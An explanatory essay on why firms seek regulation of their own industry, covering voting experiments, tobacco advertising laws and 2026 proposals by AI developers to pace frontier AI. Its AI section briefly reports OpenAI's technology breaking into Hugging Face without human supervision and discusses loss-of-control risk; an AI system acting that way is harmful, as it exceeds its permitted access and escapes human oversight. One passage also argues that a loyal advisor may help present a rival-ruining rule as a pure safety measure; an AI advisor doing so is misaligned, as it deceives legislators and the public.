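The students' mistake was to underestimate how much the tax would raise cooperation. Let β be the chance that a partner cooperates without the tax, and β′ the chance with it. A student who defects without the tax expects to earn 5 + 6β, and one who cooperates with the tax expects to earn 2 + 6β′. A student should therefore vote for the tax if it will raise cooperation by more than 50 percentage points. In groups that had started with the dilemma and received their second game at random, cooperation was 76 points higher with the tax. Students in the corresponding voting groups expected a difference of 35 points on average.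 Those who expected the smallest change were the most likely to vote for the dilemma.

Dal Bó and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Some students began with the taxed game, and their instructions described the dilemma as a change that came with a subsidy and didn't use the word "tax". Half of these students still chose the dilemma, so neither habit nor a dislike of taxes explains the result. In some sessions, one randomly picked student's choice decided the game for a group of six, so each student had a real chance of deciding the outcome. In those sessions, 53 per cent still voted for the dilemma.

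The results conflict with Gürerk's less than they first appear to. In that experiment, people could watch both groups every round and move whenever they liked. Here, participants had to predict how others would behave in a game none of them had played. When another set of students voted before every round, support for the dilemma fell from 51 per cent at the first vote, but 28 per cent still chose it at the fifth, and most of those who had tried both games had already seen cooperation rise enough to make the tax worthwhile.

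### What the advisor can add

A manager considering the brokers' rule is in much the same position as these students. The cost of 8 is certain and appears in the budget, but the benefit depends on what nine other firms will do under a rule that doesn't exist yet. If the manager expects only three of them to comply, the firm breaks even at best, and opposing the rule seems sensible.

The advisor should therefore forecast separately how many firms will comply once the rule applies, and compare that number with k, the size of the minimum viable coalition. The forecast depends mainly on whether the rule's penalties make cheating unprofitable. If they don't, the manager is right to be pessimistic, and the advisor should say so. Compliance with the students' tax was not in doubt, because the tax applied automatically.

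A further experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues tested how much such a forecast affects people's choice of game. They gave 192 more students figures on how earlier groups had behaved, then let them choose a game to play against a computer that cooperated as often as real groups had. Half of the students saw groups in which 50 per cent had cooperated in each game, and 76 per cent of these students chose the dilemma. The others saw 17 per cent cooperation in the dilemma and 83 per cent in the taxed game, and just under 42 per cent of them chose the dilemma.

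A few figures about other people's behaviour thus changed the vote by 34 percentage points, without any appeal to the public good. All of the figures were true, including those that led three quarters of the students to the worse choice, so an advisor could get the answer it wanted by choosing which past cases to mention. It should say how it selected its comparisons and include rules that firms evaded, such as the chemical industry's early codes.

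Information also had a limited effect, since the students who saw the large difference of 66 points expected a difference of only 36 on average. The repeated votes suggest that a trial period could teach a sceptical principal more than a forecast, provided that the trial is long enough for the early drawbacks to pass.

The drafter can also make the rule attractive to people who don't believe the forecast. In *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026) had participants vote between an inefficient status quo and one of several reforms. A tax similar to the one above won only 27.5 per cent support, even less than at Berkeley and Brown. They also tested what they call priority incentives, which appeal to voters who expect others to carry on as before. Support rose to 41.7 per cent for the tax combined with these incentives, and to 70 per cent for the incentives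 alone. Most of the increase came from participants with mistaken expectations.

A refund bonus works similarly, since it pays people who signed if the outcome they feared happens. The brokers could try something like it by dividing all fines among the firms that complied. A manager who expected most rivals to cheat would then expect a large payment. If the rivals complied, there would be no fines to divide, and the manager's firm would have its 12.

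Evidence also influences people who hold real power, though less predictably. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay for the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs after receiving them. In a second experiment, telling mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. But The Living Library's *The role of evidence in politics* summarises an experiment in which politicians interpreted information to fit their existing attitudes, and did so even more when they received more evidence.

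Who presents the evidence may affect whether a rule is adopted. In *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues had think tanks, newspapers and a research institution tell local policymakers about a cheap, effective policy with no ideological content. Adoption was 65 per cent higher when the sender shared the policymaker's ideology. A firm's own advisor may have a similar advantage over a campaigner, because the firm has less reason to suspect the advisor of wanting the rule for somebody else's sake. None of these studies tested that directly. The advisor could also easily lose this advantage, since one recommendation that served the public at the principal's expense could make the principal doubt the rest.

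### From students to firms

The people in these experiments had little at stake. Participants in the main study by Dal Bó and colleagues earned about $28 for half an hour, and players in the organisation game earned about €24 for two hours. A board voting on a binding rule may be deciding whether the company survives, and it has staff who can work out how rivals would respond, so it may avoid the students' mistake. However, Dal Bó and colleagues argue that ordinary citizens probably misjudge real policies more often than the experiment suggests, because its participants were students at elite universities choosing between two very simple games.

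Most of these games also gave every player the same payoffs. Real firms differ, and Dal Bó and colleagues cite earlier work on shared resources in which differences between players made voting outcomes less efficient. In the organisation game, no player had a lead to lose and no new competitor could enter. The experimenters usually wrote the rules and guaranteed they would work, while the brokers would have to negotiate a text and then trust a regulator to apply it.

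A student who votes for a tax also pays it and receives its benefits. In a company, these can be different people. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit bears the cost of restraint at once and may have left by the time rivals comply. Better information could partly correct the students' mistaken belief, but it won't help if the manager understands the forecast and opposes the rule to protect the bonus. In that case, an advisor whose principal is the company should take the matter to the board. A government has the same problem when its ministers face an election before the benefits arrive. Experiments in which students or language models play these games can't show how common such cases are.

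## Telling a shared limit from a rule that burdens rivals

In the ten-firm example, a universal rule leaves every firm 12 better off. A loyal advisor might instead find a rule that makes its principal 20 better off and puts two of the principal's rivals out of business. The two proposals can look alike to an outsider, because in both a firm asks the government to restrict its own industry. Three economic theories explain why a firm would do this.

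### Why firms ask for regulation

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain the regulation they live under and benefit most from it. An industry may want the state to use its power to compel people, which no company has, to provide a subsidy, raise barriers against new competitors, act against substitute products, or enforce prices. Stigler expected every industry with enough political influence to seek control over entry. A subsidy is less attractive because it draws in newcomers, who then share it. When he wrote, more than 5,000 applicants a year applied for interstate licences in American trucking, yet the number of licensed carriers had been falling for decades while the freight they hauled grew immensely.

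Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to them. The limits were looser where farms had more trucks, and where trucks threatened the railways less because the average rail journey was long. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on a truck that served two or more and therefore competed with the trains. However, states with better road surfaces also allowed heavier trucks, as a legislature that cared only about its roads would have done. So the interests of farmers and railways explain only part of the rule.

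An essay in ProMarket defends the paper but lists overclaiming as the first of its five main weaknesses. Economists now associate the paper with regulatory capture, which means an industry's control of the rule or regulator that should restrain it, though Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase there. (The investor David Sacks has accused AI companies of seeking it.)

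Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, asked when a dominant firm with many small competitors would gain from a measure that raised those competitors' costs, even if its own costs rose too. Such a measure can be profitable immediately, because rivals with higher costs produce less, which lets the dominant firm charge more or sell more even if no rival closes. By contrast, a firm that cuts its prices to drive out rivals loses money at once and may never recover it. One way to raise rivals' costs is a compulsory product standard that the dominant firm already meets.

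The measure pays if it raises the market price by more than it raises the dominant firm's average cost. For small changes, this means that

rise in own average cost < rise in rivals' marginal cost × (1 − σ)εₛ / ((1 − σ)εₛ + ε)

Here σ is the dominant firm's market share, and ε and εₛ are elasticities. When the price rises by 1 per cent, customers buy ε per cent less and rivals produce εₛ per cent more. Suppose the dominant firm has 60 per cent of the market, ε is 0.5 and εₛ is 2. The fraction is then 0.8/1.3, or about 62 per cent. A rule that adds 10 to rivals' cost of producing one more unit raises the price by about 6, so the dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than 6 to its own average cost.

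A fixed cost, such as a licence fee, doesn't change what it costs to produce one more unit, so it affects the price only if it drives firms out or keeps new ones from entering. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, note that most of the theory has dealt with variable costs, but fixed costs are common in regulation.

Suppose a large freight broker handles 80 loads a day and a small one handles 20, and each earns 5 per load. A new rule requires every broker to maintain a compliance department, which costs 120 a day whatever the broker's size.

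| | Large broker's daily profit | Small broker's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 400 | 100 |
| Both obey the rule and stay open | 280 | −20 |
| The small broker closes and its customers switch | 380 | – |
| The large broker then raises its price by 1 and loses 5 loads | 450 | – |

The large broker spends 120 on compliance and still ends up 50 better off, but only because the small broker closes. If the small broker stayed open, the large one would lose 120. In the ten-firm example, each firm gets its 12 while all nine rivals stay in business under the same limit. An advisor can separate the two cases by asking whether its principal would still gain if the rule did not reduce any rival's ability to compete with it.

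The economist Bruce Yandle explained how rules that burden rivals win public support. While reviewing proposed regulations for the federal government in the 1970s, he was surprised to meet industry representatives who feared he might get rid of costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) compares them to bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally. Baptists campaign for laws that close bars on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support the same laws because they sell more when the bars are closed. Yandle thought such alliances were most successful when the public was already worried about a real problem, as it was about alcohol.

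The theories predict different supporters. If Stigler is right about a rule, the established firms should support it together because it benefits them and harms customers and would-be competitors. If a firm is using the rule to raise its rivals' costs, those rivals should oppose the rule. Yandle's theory is compatible with either pattern, but it also predicts campaigners who want the rule for moral reasons. Two American tobacco laws test these predictions.

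### The ban on broadcast cigarette advertising

In the 1960s, six companies sold more than 99 per cent of American cigarettes. According to Doron, in *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* (1979), they competed mostly through advertising, and a Philip Morris executive said its main purpose was to get smokers to switch brands. If so, the companies were in a social dilemma, because each had to advertise as long as the others did. The industry spent an average of over $60 million more a year on advertising in 1964–71 than in 1956–63, an increase of about half, yet cigarette consumption per person was falling.

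The commercials also gave opponents of smoking free airtime. The Federal Communications Commission's Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to present both sides of a controversial issue, and in 1967 the commission applied it to cigarettes. Stations had to broadcast one anti-smoking message for every four cigarette commercials, according to *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*. Lewit, Coate and Grossman (1981), in *The Effects of Government Regulation on Teenage Smoking*, report that the three main networks broadcast 1,560 such messages in 1970, with a market value of $75 million. Cigarette consumption per person fell an average of 2.6 per cent a year from 1968 to 1970, when the messages were on air.

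In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, who chaired the executive committee of the cigarette companies' trade association, offered to take all cigarette advertising off the air by September 1970. His only condition was an exemption from antitrust law, since a joint withdrawal might have counted as collusion. The companies also rejected the broadcasters' plan to phase out the commercials over four years. Congress then banned the commercials from 2 January 1971, which gave the companies a limit they couldn't safely have agreed on by themselves. Once the commercials ended, the Fairness Doctrine no longer entitled opponents of smoking to free airtime, and their messages became much rarer.

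The industry spent $80 million less on advertising in 1971 than in 1970, and its total sales grew an average of 2.5 per cent a year over the next five years. Doron concluded that the industry had thrived because of the ban. But he compared consumption per person before the ban with total sales after it, and total sales also grow with the population, so his figures overstate the turnaround. The savings may also have been temporary. Doron put advertising spending in the five years after 1971 below its 1964–71 average, whereas *The impact of advertising regulation on industry* describes data in which spending passed its pre-ban level within five years.

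It is even less clear what happened to profits. In 1968 the brokerage firm Smith Barney estimated that a ban would have raised that year's earnings per share by roughly 25 per cent at R.J. Reynolds and by over 60 per cent at two smaller companies, Lorillard and Liggett and Myers. Later research is divided. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) found that advertising had stimulated competition before the ban, which suggests that the companies gained from the ban. However, Bihari and Seldon (2006) found that it reduced their market power, and Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, reported stock-market results that conflicted with an earlier study's. Motta argues that, in theory, a ban is more likely to raise profits when advertising does little to expand total demand or to make brands seem different. Cigarette advertising may have done little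 to expand demand, but it probably did a lot to distinguish Marlboro from Camel.

The public may not have lost much either. Lewit and colleagues used data on 5,308 people aged 12 to 17 and found that the free messages had substantially reduced teenage smoking. But extrapolating from these results, they estimated that the advertising ban was as effective as the messages. Another group of researchers attributed the fall in smoking to a delayed response to the Surgeon General's 1964 report on its dangers, in which case the messages had achieved little.

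Even with these doubts, the ban fits Stigler's theory best. The six companies offered to accept it together, and new companies would have found it hard to enter the market without national advertising. Smith Barney did not expect the ban to hurt the smaller rivals, and forecast the largest percentage gains for two of them. An account in the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy describes massive pressure against the bill from tobacco companies and broadcasters, but the broadcasters had more reason to object because they stood to lose about $220 million a year.

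A loyal advisor to any of the six companies could therefore have recommended the ban as a shared limit, since it restricted every firm in the same way and saved them all money, at least at first. But a rule that is fair between competitors can still leave outsiders worse off, in this case the people the free messages had been helping to quit, who had no say in the agreement.

### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

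A 2009 law divided the tobacco companies. It gave the Food and Drug Administration broad powers over cigarettes for the first time, including the final say over new products. It also required larger warnings, restricted vending machines, banned most flavoured products and curbed printed advertisements aimed at children, according to Claims Journal's *Reynolds, Others Sue to Stop Parts of U.S. Tobacco Law* (2009). Altria, the parent of Philip Morris and the largest American tobacco company, supported the law, but Reynolds and Lorillard sued to overturn parts of it.

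The Senate passed a similar bill in 2004 and the House passed another in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation*. Critics called the 2007 version the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Oneindia (2007) quoted an analyst who thought Reynolds feared Camel would be stuck at a 10 per cent market share. If companies have fewer ways to reach smokers, fewer smokers will change brands, and the leading brand is likely to stay in the lead. In CSP Daily News' *Obama Bound*, Reynolds also argued that the bill would make it harder to develop less harmful products. That would have hurt any company that hoped to overtake Marlboro with a new product.

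Reynolds had an obvious interest in making this argument, and analysts were predicting the effects of a law that had not yet passed. Analysts told Oneindia that Philip Morris also wanted to reduce its legal risks and make regulation more predictable. *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) draws on the company's internal documents and concludes that supporting regulation could improve its image and perhaps protect it from lawsuits. *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation enhance its image* (UCSF, 2005) reports that the company's own market research found 63 per cent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe.

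Not all of these motives fit the theory of raising rivals' costs, because a better public image or fewer lawsuits would help Philip Morris even if Reynolds lost nothing. *Big Tobacco Could See Big Benefits in FDA Regulations* summarises a newspaper report in which some experts expected the law to force out small companies that were cutting into the profits of both Philip Morris and Reynolds. So Reynolds may have gained from one part of the law, even though it opposed the law because of other parts.

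The alliance behind the law resembled the one Yandle described. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids supported the bill on health grounds. Its spokesman conceded to Investor's Business Daily that the bill could strengthen Philip Morris's position but stressed the need to involve the FDA.

### Checking a proposed rule

An advisor usually knows why its principal wants a rule. Outsiders have to judge from the text and the sponsor's behaviour, and the advisor should expect them to. Both can start by asking whether the rule would take away something the sponsor now uses. The brokers' rule requires a person to make the final decision on large contracts. A principal that has already automated those decisions would give something up, but if it has always kept people in charge because its customers insist, the rule restricts only its rivals. Such a rule may still be worthwhile, but the sponsor can't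 present its support as a sacrifice. Even a real loss doesn't prove that a proposal is public-spirited, since the cigarette companies gave up something valuable in 1971 and still expected to profit.

Exemptions deserve a close look, including those created by a definition. The brokers' rule covers contracts above a certain value, and a broker that mostly handles smaller ones could propose a threshold that exempts most of its business. But the firm that benefits from an exemption isn't always the rule's sponsor. The 2009 ban on flavours exempted menthol, and according to a headline in SourceWatch's *FDA tobacco bill watch*, a Black organisation withdrew its support for the bill because of this. Lorillard, which sold the Newport menthol brand, benefited from the exemption but still sued over the law.

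The next thing to compare is the cost per unit. In the earlier example, the compliance department costs the large broker 1.50 per load and the small one 6. If the rule instead cost every broker 1.20 per load and prices stayed the same, the large broker would earn 304 and the small one 76. Both would stay open, and the large broker would oppose the rule. The drafter can often bring the costs per load closer together by basing fees on volume or letting small firms share an auditor.

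It also matters who writes the standard and who audits it. In 1999 the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an American scientific body, to report on tobacco products that claim to reduce harm. According to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration*, Philip Morris saw a chance to influence the scientific evaluation and worked with lawyers and consultants to find ways to take part. An industry's participation proves little by itself, because its employees often know the most about the subject. The nuclear industry's inspectors, for example, were effective partly because they had run plants themselves. Suspicion is more justified if one firm supplies the experts or sells the equipment that everyone would need to comply.

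A more hypothetical check is whether the sponsor would still accept the rule if its market share fell. The large broker gains from the compliance department requirement at 80 loads a day, but would have to close if it handled only 20. An advisor can ask its principal this question directly, and the answer is useful even to a selfish principal, because the rule may outlast its market lead. Outsiders can check whether similar firms with smaller shares support the rule. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the 2009 law, which suggests that a smaller Philip Morris might have opposed it too.

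Finally, the sponsor may lobby against stricter versions of the rule. *Hiding in the Shadows* describes how Philip Morris used trade associations and other businesses to fight a Massachusetts regulation that required companies to disclose what was in their cigarettes. Around the time of the broadcast ban, cigarette companies went to court for the right to answer any anti-smoking messages that stations continued to broadcast. The court upheld the commission's decision that stations didn't have to give the companies airtime.

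This check can also mislead. In the earlier layoffs example, firms gained from limiting automation up to a point and lost from anything stricter, so a firm could honestly support the moderate limit and oppose the strict one. Its opposition is more revealing if the stricter version would better achieve the rule's stated purpose and would mainly burden that firm.

The 1971 ban would do fairly well on several of these checks, because it treated the six companies alike and had no compliance cost that was harder on the small ones. But the checks mostly detect harm to rivals, so someone has to work out separately what customers or the public would lose, as Representative Bob Eckhardt of Texas did when he warned that the ban would end the debate over the dangers of smoking.

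### Whether mixed motives matter

A rule can do good even if its sponsor supports it for selfish reasons. DuPont may have expected to make money from substitutes for CFCs, but the treaty it supported still protected the ozone layer. Similarly, we can't tell from bootleggers' profits whether closing bars on Sundays reduces drunkenness. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a moderate version of Stigler's theory by the economist Sam Peltzman, who accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still weaken competition. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can, but few people would abolish the requirement for that reason.

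The same is true of the large broker's compliance department. It costs 120 a day to run, and the five lost loads would have earned 25. Customers who no longer ship those loads lose up to 5 more, so the total cost to everyone is at most 150. If the department prevents 200 a day in harm to the public, the rule is worth having, even though it ruins the small broker and enriches the large one.

But the sponsor's motive is likely to affect the rule's details. A bootlegger who wants the bars closed on Sundays, for example, will not ask for more police to catch bootleggers. Suppose the version that costs 1.20 per load would prevent the same harm. It would cost 120 a day in total, keep both brokers open and leave prices unchanged, so the public should prefer it. But the large broker earns 450 a day under the fixed-cost version and only 304 under this one, so it would be worth spending up to 146 a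 day to get the worse rule. The customers who would then pay 1 more per load have little reason to hire a lobbyist.

Some details of the 2009 law are consistent with this concern. *Compromise or Capitulation?* criticises the law for preventing states and cities from setting most of their own product standards, and for requiring the regulator to consider whether a standard is technically achievable and whether it might create demand for smuggled goods. Both considerations are reasonable, but they give companies grounds for years of lawsuits. A health organisation could therefore have been right both to accept Philip Morris's support for the law and to distrust the company's amendments. The company's motive is a reason to read the text more carefully, but it matters less once someone independent has checked what each clause does.

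### What loyalty permits

If the large broker cares only about profit, its best option is the fixed-cost rule, which earns it 450 a day, compared with 400 under no rule and 304 under the fairer version. A loyal advisor that recommended the fairer version would be giving away its principal's money to benefit others. The advisor should tell the principal that most of the gain comes from ruining a rival, since the principal may have scruples about that or worry about its reputation. If the principal doesn't mind, loyalty gives the advisor no reason to object, or even to refuse to help present the rule to legislators as a pure safety measure. An advisor that refused would be acting on a separate commitment, such as a duty not to deceive others.

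A principal can also have selfish reasons to prefer a shared limit. A rule that ruins rivals can't take the form of a conditional commitment, because the rivals wouldn't sign it. They will also fight it in the legislature and perhaps in court, as Reynolds and Lorillard did. If such a rule would bring the principal 20 but the opposition reduces its chance of adoption to 30 per cent, it is worth 6 on average. A shared limit that would bring 12 and has a 70 per cent chance of adoption is worth 8.4, so the loyal advisor should recommend it if the two campaigns cost the same.

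If the rivals are too small to resist much, the chances may be about equal, and the same advisor should recommend the rule that ruins them.

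## AI developers that asked to be regulated

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies asked governments to restrict companies like their own. Critics accuse them of wanting rules that burden smaller rivals. The companies say that each of them would like the industry to slow down but expects to lose ground by slowing down alone.

### From a promise to a request for laws

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped the promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This differs from a commitment to pause if rivals do too, because the condition is Anthropic's own lead, which a rival can't satisfy by promising restraint.

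In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *Policy on the AI Exponential* to ask for binding rules like those for aircraft. Until then the company had mainly supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. He explained that a stricter law in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless requirements and missed the real risks, because nobody yet knew what form they would take. He now thought the risks were clear, above all because Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much damage AI could do to cybersecurity. He wanted outsiders to test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

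By mid-July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI had published plans too. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three men wanted independent tests before release and a single US-led body to set standards. They differed on how much power the government should have. That month, staff at AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, a phrase Amodei later adopted.

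OpenAI went further on 9 September, when its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. NDTV reported that the company also endorsed four Californian bills, including some it had lobbied against. Weeks earlier, the public had learned that OpenAI's technology had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, without human supervision.

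Three days after Lehane's statement, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could cause catastrophic damage. He immediately committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Common limits on the pace of progress would require other companies to take part, and he noted that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Altman answered, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*, and OpenAI made the same commitment on evaluators.

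On 29 September leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei welcomed it, but InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his warning that if one company retreated from its voluntary commitments, that would be enough to endanger the public.

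On 30 November, Amodei published five principles for a law. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, pointed out that no new laws had been passed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's September essay.

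| Date in 2026 | Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would be exempt | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Amodei's testing law | Release of models above a computing threshold | Developers of smaller models | The government, using an agency or authorised private testers |
| July | Hassabis's standards body | Release of frontier models | Everyone but the developers of the most powerful models | One American-led body |
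| 9 September | OpenAI's federal framework | Testing, cybersecurity and incident reporting | All but a handful of developers, and open models | The federal government |
| 12 September | Amodei's three steps | Safety practices inside companies, then the pace of progress | Companies behind the frontier | Outside evaluators, then governments |
| 29 September | White House accord | Signatories' internal controls and audits | Companies that did not sign | Nobody |
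| 30 November | Amodei's five principles | Training and internal use as well as release | Companies behind the frontier | An agency that can block a model |
| 30 November | Altman and Brockman's limits | How capable AI may become relative to people | Not specified | Not specified |

### Why the later proposals reach inside the company

In June Amodei wanted the government to be able to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. By November he wanted this power to cover training and internal use too. A rule about releases wouldn't apply to a company that uses an unreleased model to help design the next one.

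Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems build better AI systems. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed column, describes the limit as a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, except probably for safety and security work. An agency could lengthen the wait.

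The other principles would require companies to assess risks before training a frontier model, submit to tests by the government or licensed testers, and accept evaluators on their premises. An agency would also set capability thresholds, each with its own safety requirements, and block any model that passed a threshold without meeting its requirements. It could do so even if the model posed no imminent danger.

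OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* is less specific. Altman and Brockman want limits that rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. They suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score that is lower the better a language model predicts text. They want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

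A shared measure would help companies write a rule, because a limit needs a number that outsiders can check. But perplexity depends on which text the tester chooses, so somebody would have to run the same test on every company's models. Altman and Brockman don't say who would do that, or who would punish a company that crosses a threshold too early, so their proposal is closer to the accord than to a binding rule.

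### The charge of regulatory capture

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the reaction to Amodei's November principles was chilly outside Anthropic. The best-known critic is David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser and now co-chair of the president's science and technology council. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects his remarks. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that threatened start-ups.

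In August 2026 Sacks criticised a proposal, which he attributed to both Amodei and Hassabis, for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American securities firms regulate themselves. He thought the comparison misleading because the AI regulator would answer to the government and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line while China moved ahead.

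On 30 November he objected that testing and audits are largely fixed costs, which a big laboratory with one family of models can absorb but which don't suit the many small custom models that businesses use. The freight broker's compliance department is an example of the same problem.

Amodei replies that small developers would have little or nothing to comply with. He wrote that the regulation Anthropic supports applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Lawfare notes his repeated requests that lawmakers spare smaller companies. OpenAI took this position as early as 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warning against applying similar standards to much weaker technology.

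The dispute is largely about where the law sets its threshold. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs to train a model. Leading models use about 10²⁷, or 100 times as many. HotAir reproduces a claim that Anthropic's lobbyists had circulated sample legislation with this 10²⁵ threshold, and that the laws of California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶.

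If the claim is accurate, the threshold is hard to reconcile with Amodei's assurance, unless another clause, such as a minimum revenue, narrows it. A fixed threshold will also cover more companies each year as computing gets cheaper. An advisor that wanted the rule to be a shared limit would recommend a higher threshold, or one that rises as frontier models advance. Either change would remove Sacks's best argument without disadvantaging Anthropic.

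A higher threshold has a drawback too, because the exemption that protects many small developers also covers some of the models that worry safety advocates. VandeHei and Allen note that these advocates are concerned about small models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. OpenAI would base its rules on what a model can do, which could cover a dangerous small model, but it would also forbid using the rules to restrict open models.

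An exemption wouldn't reassure some smaller developers. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argued that rules aimed only at laboratories with large legal teams let those laboratories write the rules and then shut others out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports his complaint that Amodei discusses at length how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could switch it off. Amodei had considered that danger, since in June he had asked for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though writing such safeguards is harder than promising them.

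Le Pogam worries about a start-up that hopes to reach the frontier later. Such a company would have to buy an enormous amount of computing anyway, so audits would probably add little to its costs. A long wait for approval could hurt it more, since it might have only one model to sell, while established rivals could rely on income from older models.

### China and the limits of an American law

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and in a race it matters a great deal who is bound. HotAir reports that Chinese laboratories released the weights of new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, and that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. Chinese open models can be up to 30 times cheaper. InfoCom reports that President Trump has cited the risk that China will catch up as a reason for lighter rules.

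Amodei accepts that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If each 60-to-90-day wait delayed the next model by its full length and Chinese developers lost no time, two to six waits would erase the lead. The real effect would be smaller, because a company could continue research with its older models while it waited, but the objection is serious over several generations of models.

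To slow Chinese developers, Dario Amodei wants the United States to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off Chinese customers' remote access to data centres, and protect model weights from theft. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists three bills on chips and equipment that he asked Congress to pass. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who wants stricter limits, supports these bills in his critique *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says.

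Export controls may make a treaty harder to reach. Countries could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions by meeting its limits, but Amodei wants to keep the export controls while pursuing an agreement with China, so a Chinese promise of restraint would not lift them. China's state-run Global Times called his September essay a "Cold War playbook", and HotAir expects no Chinese company to admit Western auditors. But China's framework for AI safety warns about recursive self-improvement, and the two governments have agreed on a hotline for AI incidents. China and the US may therefore share an interest that a treaty could serve, though the controls do little to bring one about.

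Amodei refuses to support a full pause partly because of the same gap in coverage. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes careful companies can build it safely. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes the opposite criticism, that his plan is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

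Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If Amodei would, he objects only to a rule with incomplete coverage, as the broker does. If he wouldn't, he expects to gain from continuing even when everyone could stop, and no improvement in enforcement will persuade him.

### Restraint, matching and racing before there is a law

While Congress has deliberated, the companies that asked for a law have restrained themselves in some ways, offered to restrain themselves further if their rivals did the same, and kept racing while they campaigned for the law.

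Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training a model, from November to January. Amodei said the delay of at least six weeks would allow the company to improve its security and the new model's alignment, and that he would extend it if progress was too slow. He called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow.

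OpenAI temporarily stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September. Altman and Brockman wrote that this had a "real competitive cost", and that they were making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Neither company gave figures for its costs, so it's hard to know how much business they gave up. Anthropic's share price rose by about 8 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. It's hard to tell how much the delay affected the price, because the company had been publicly traded for less than two weeks and other AI shares were moving too.

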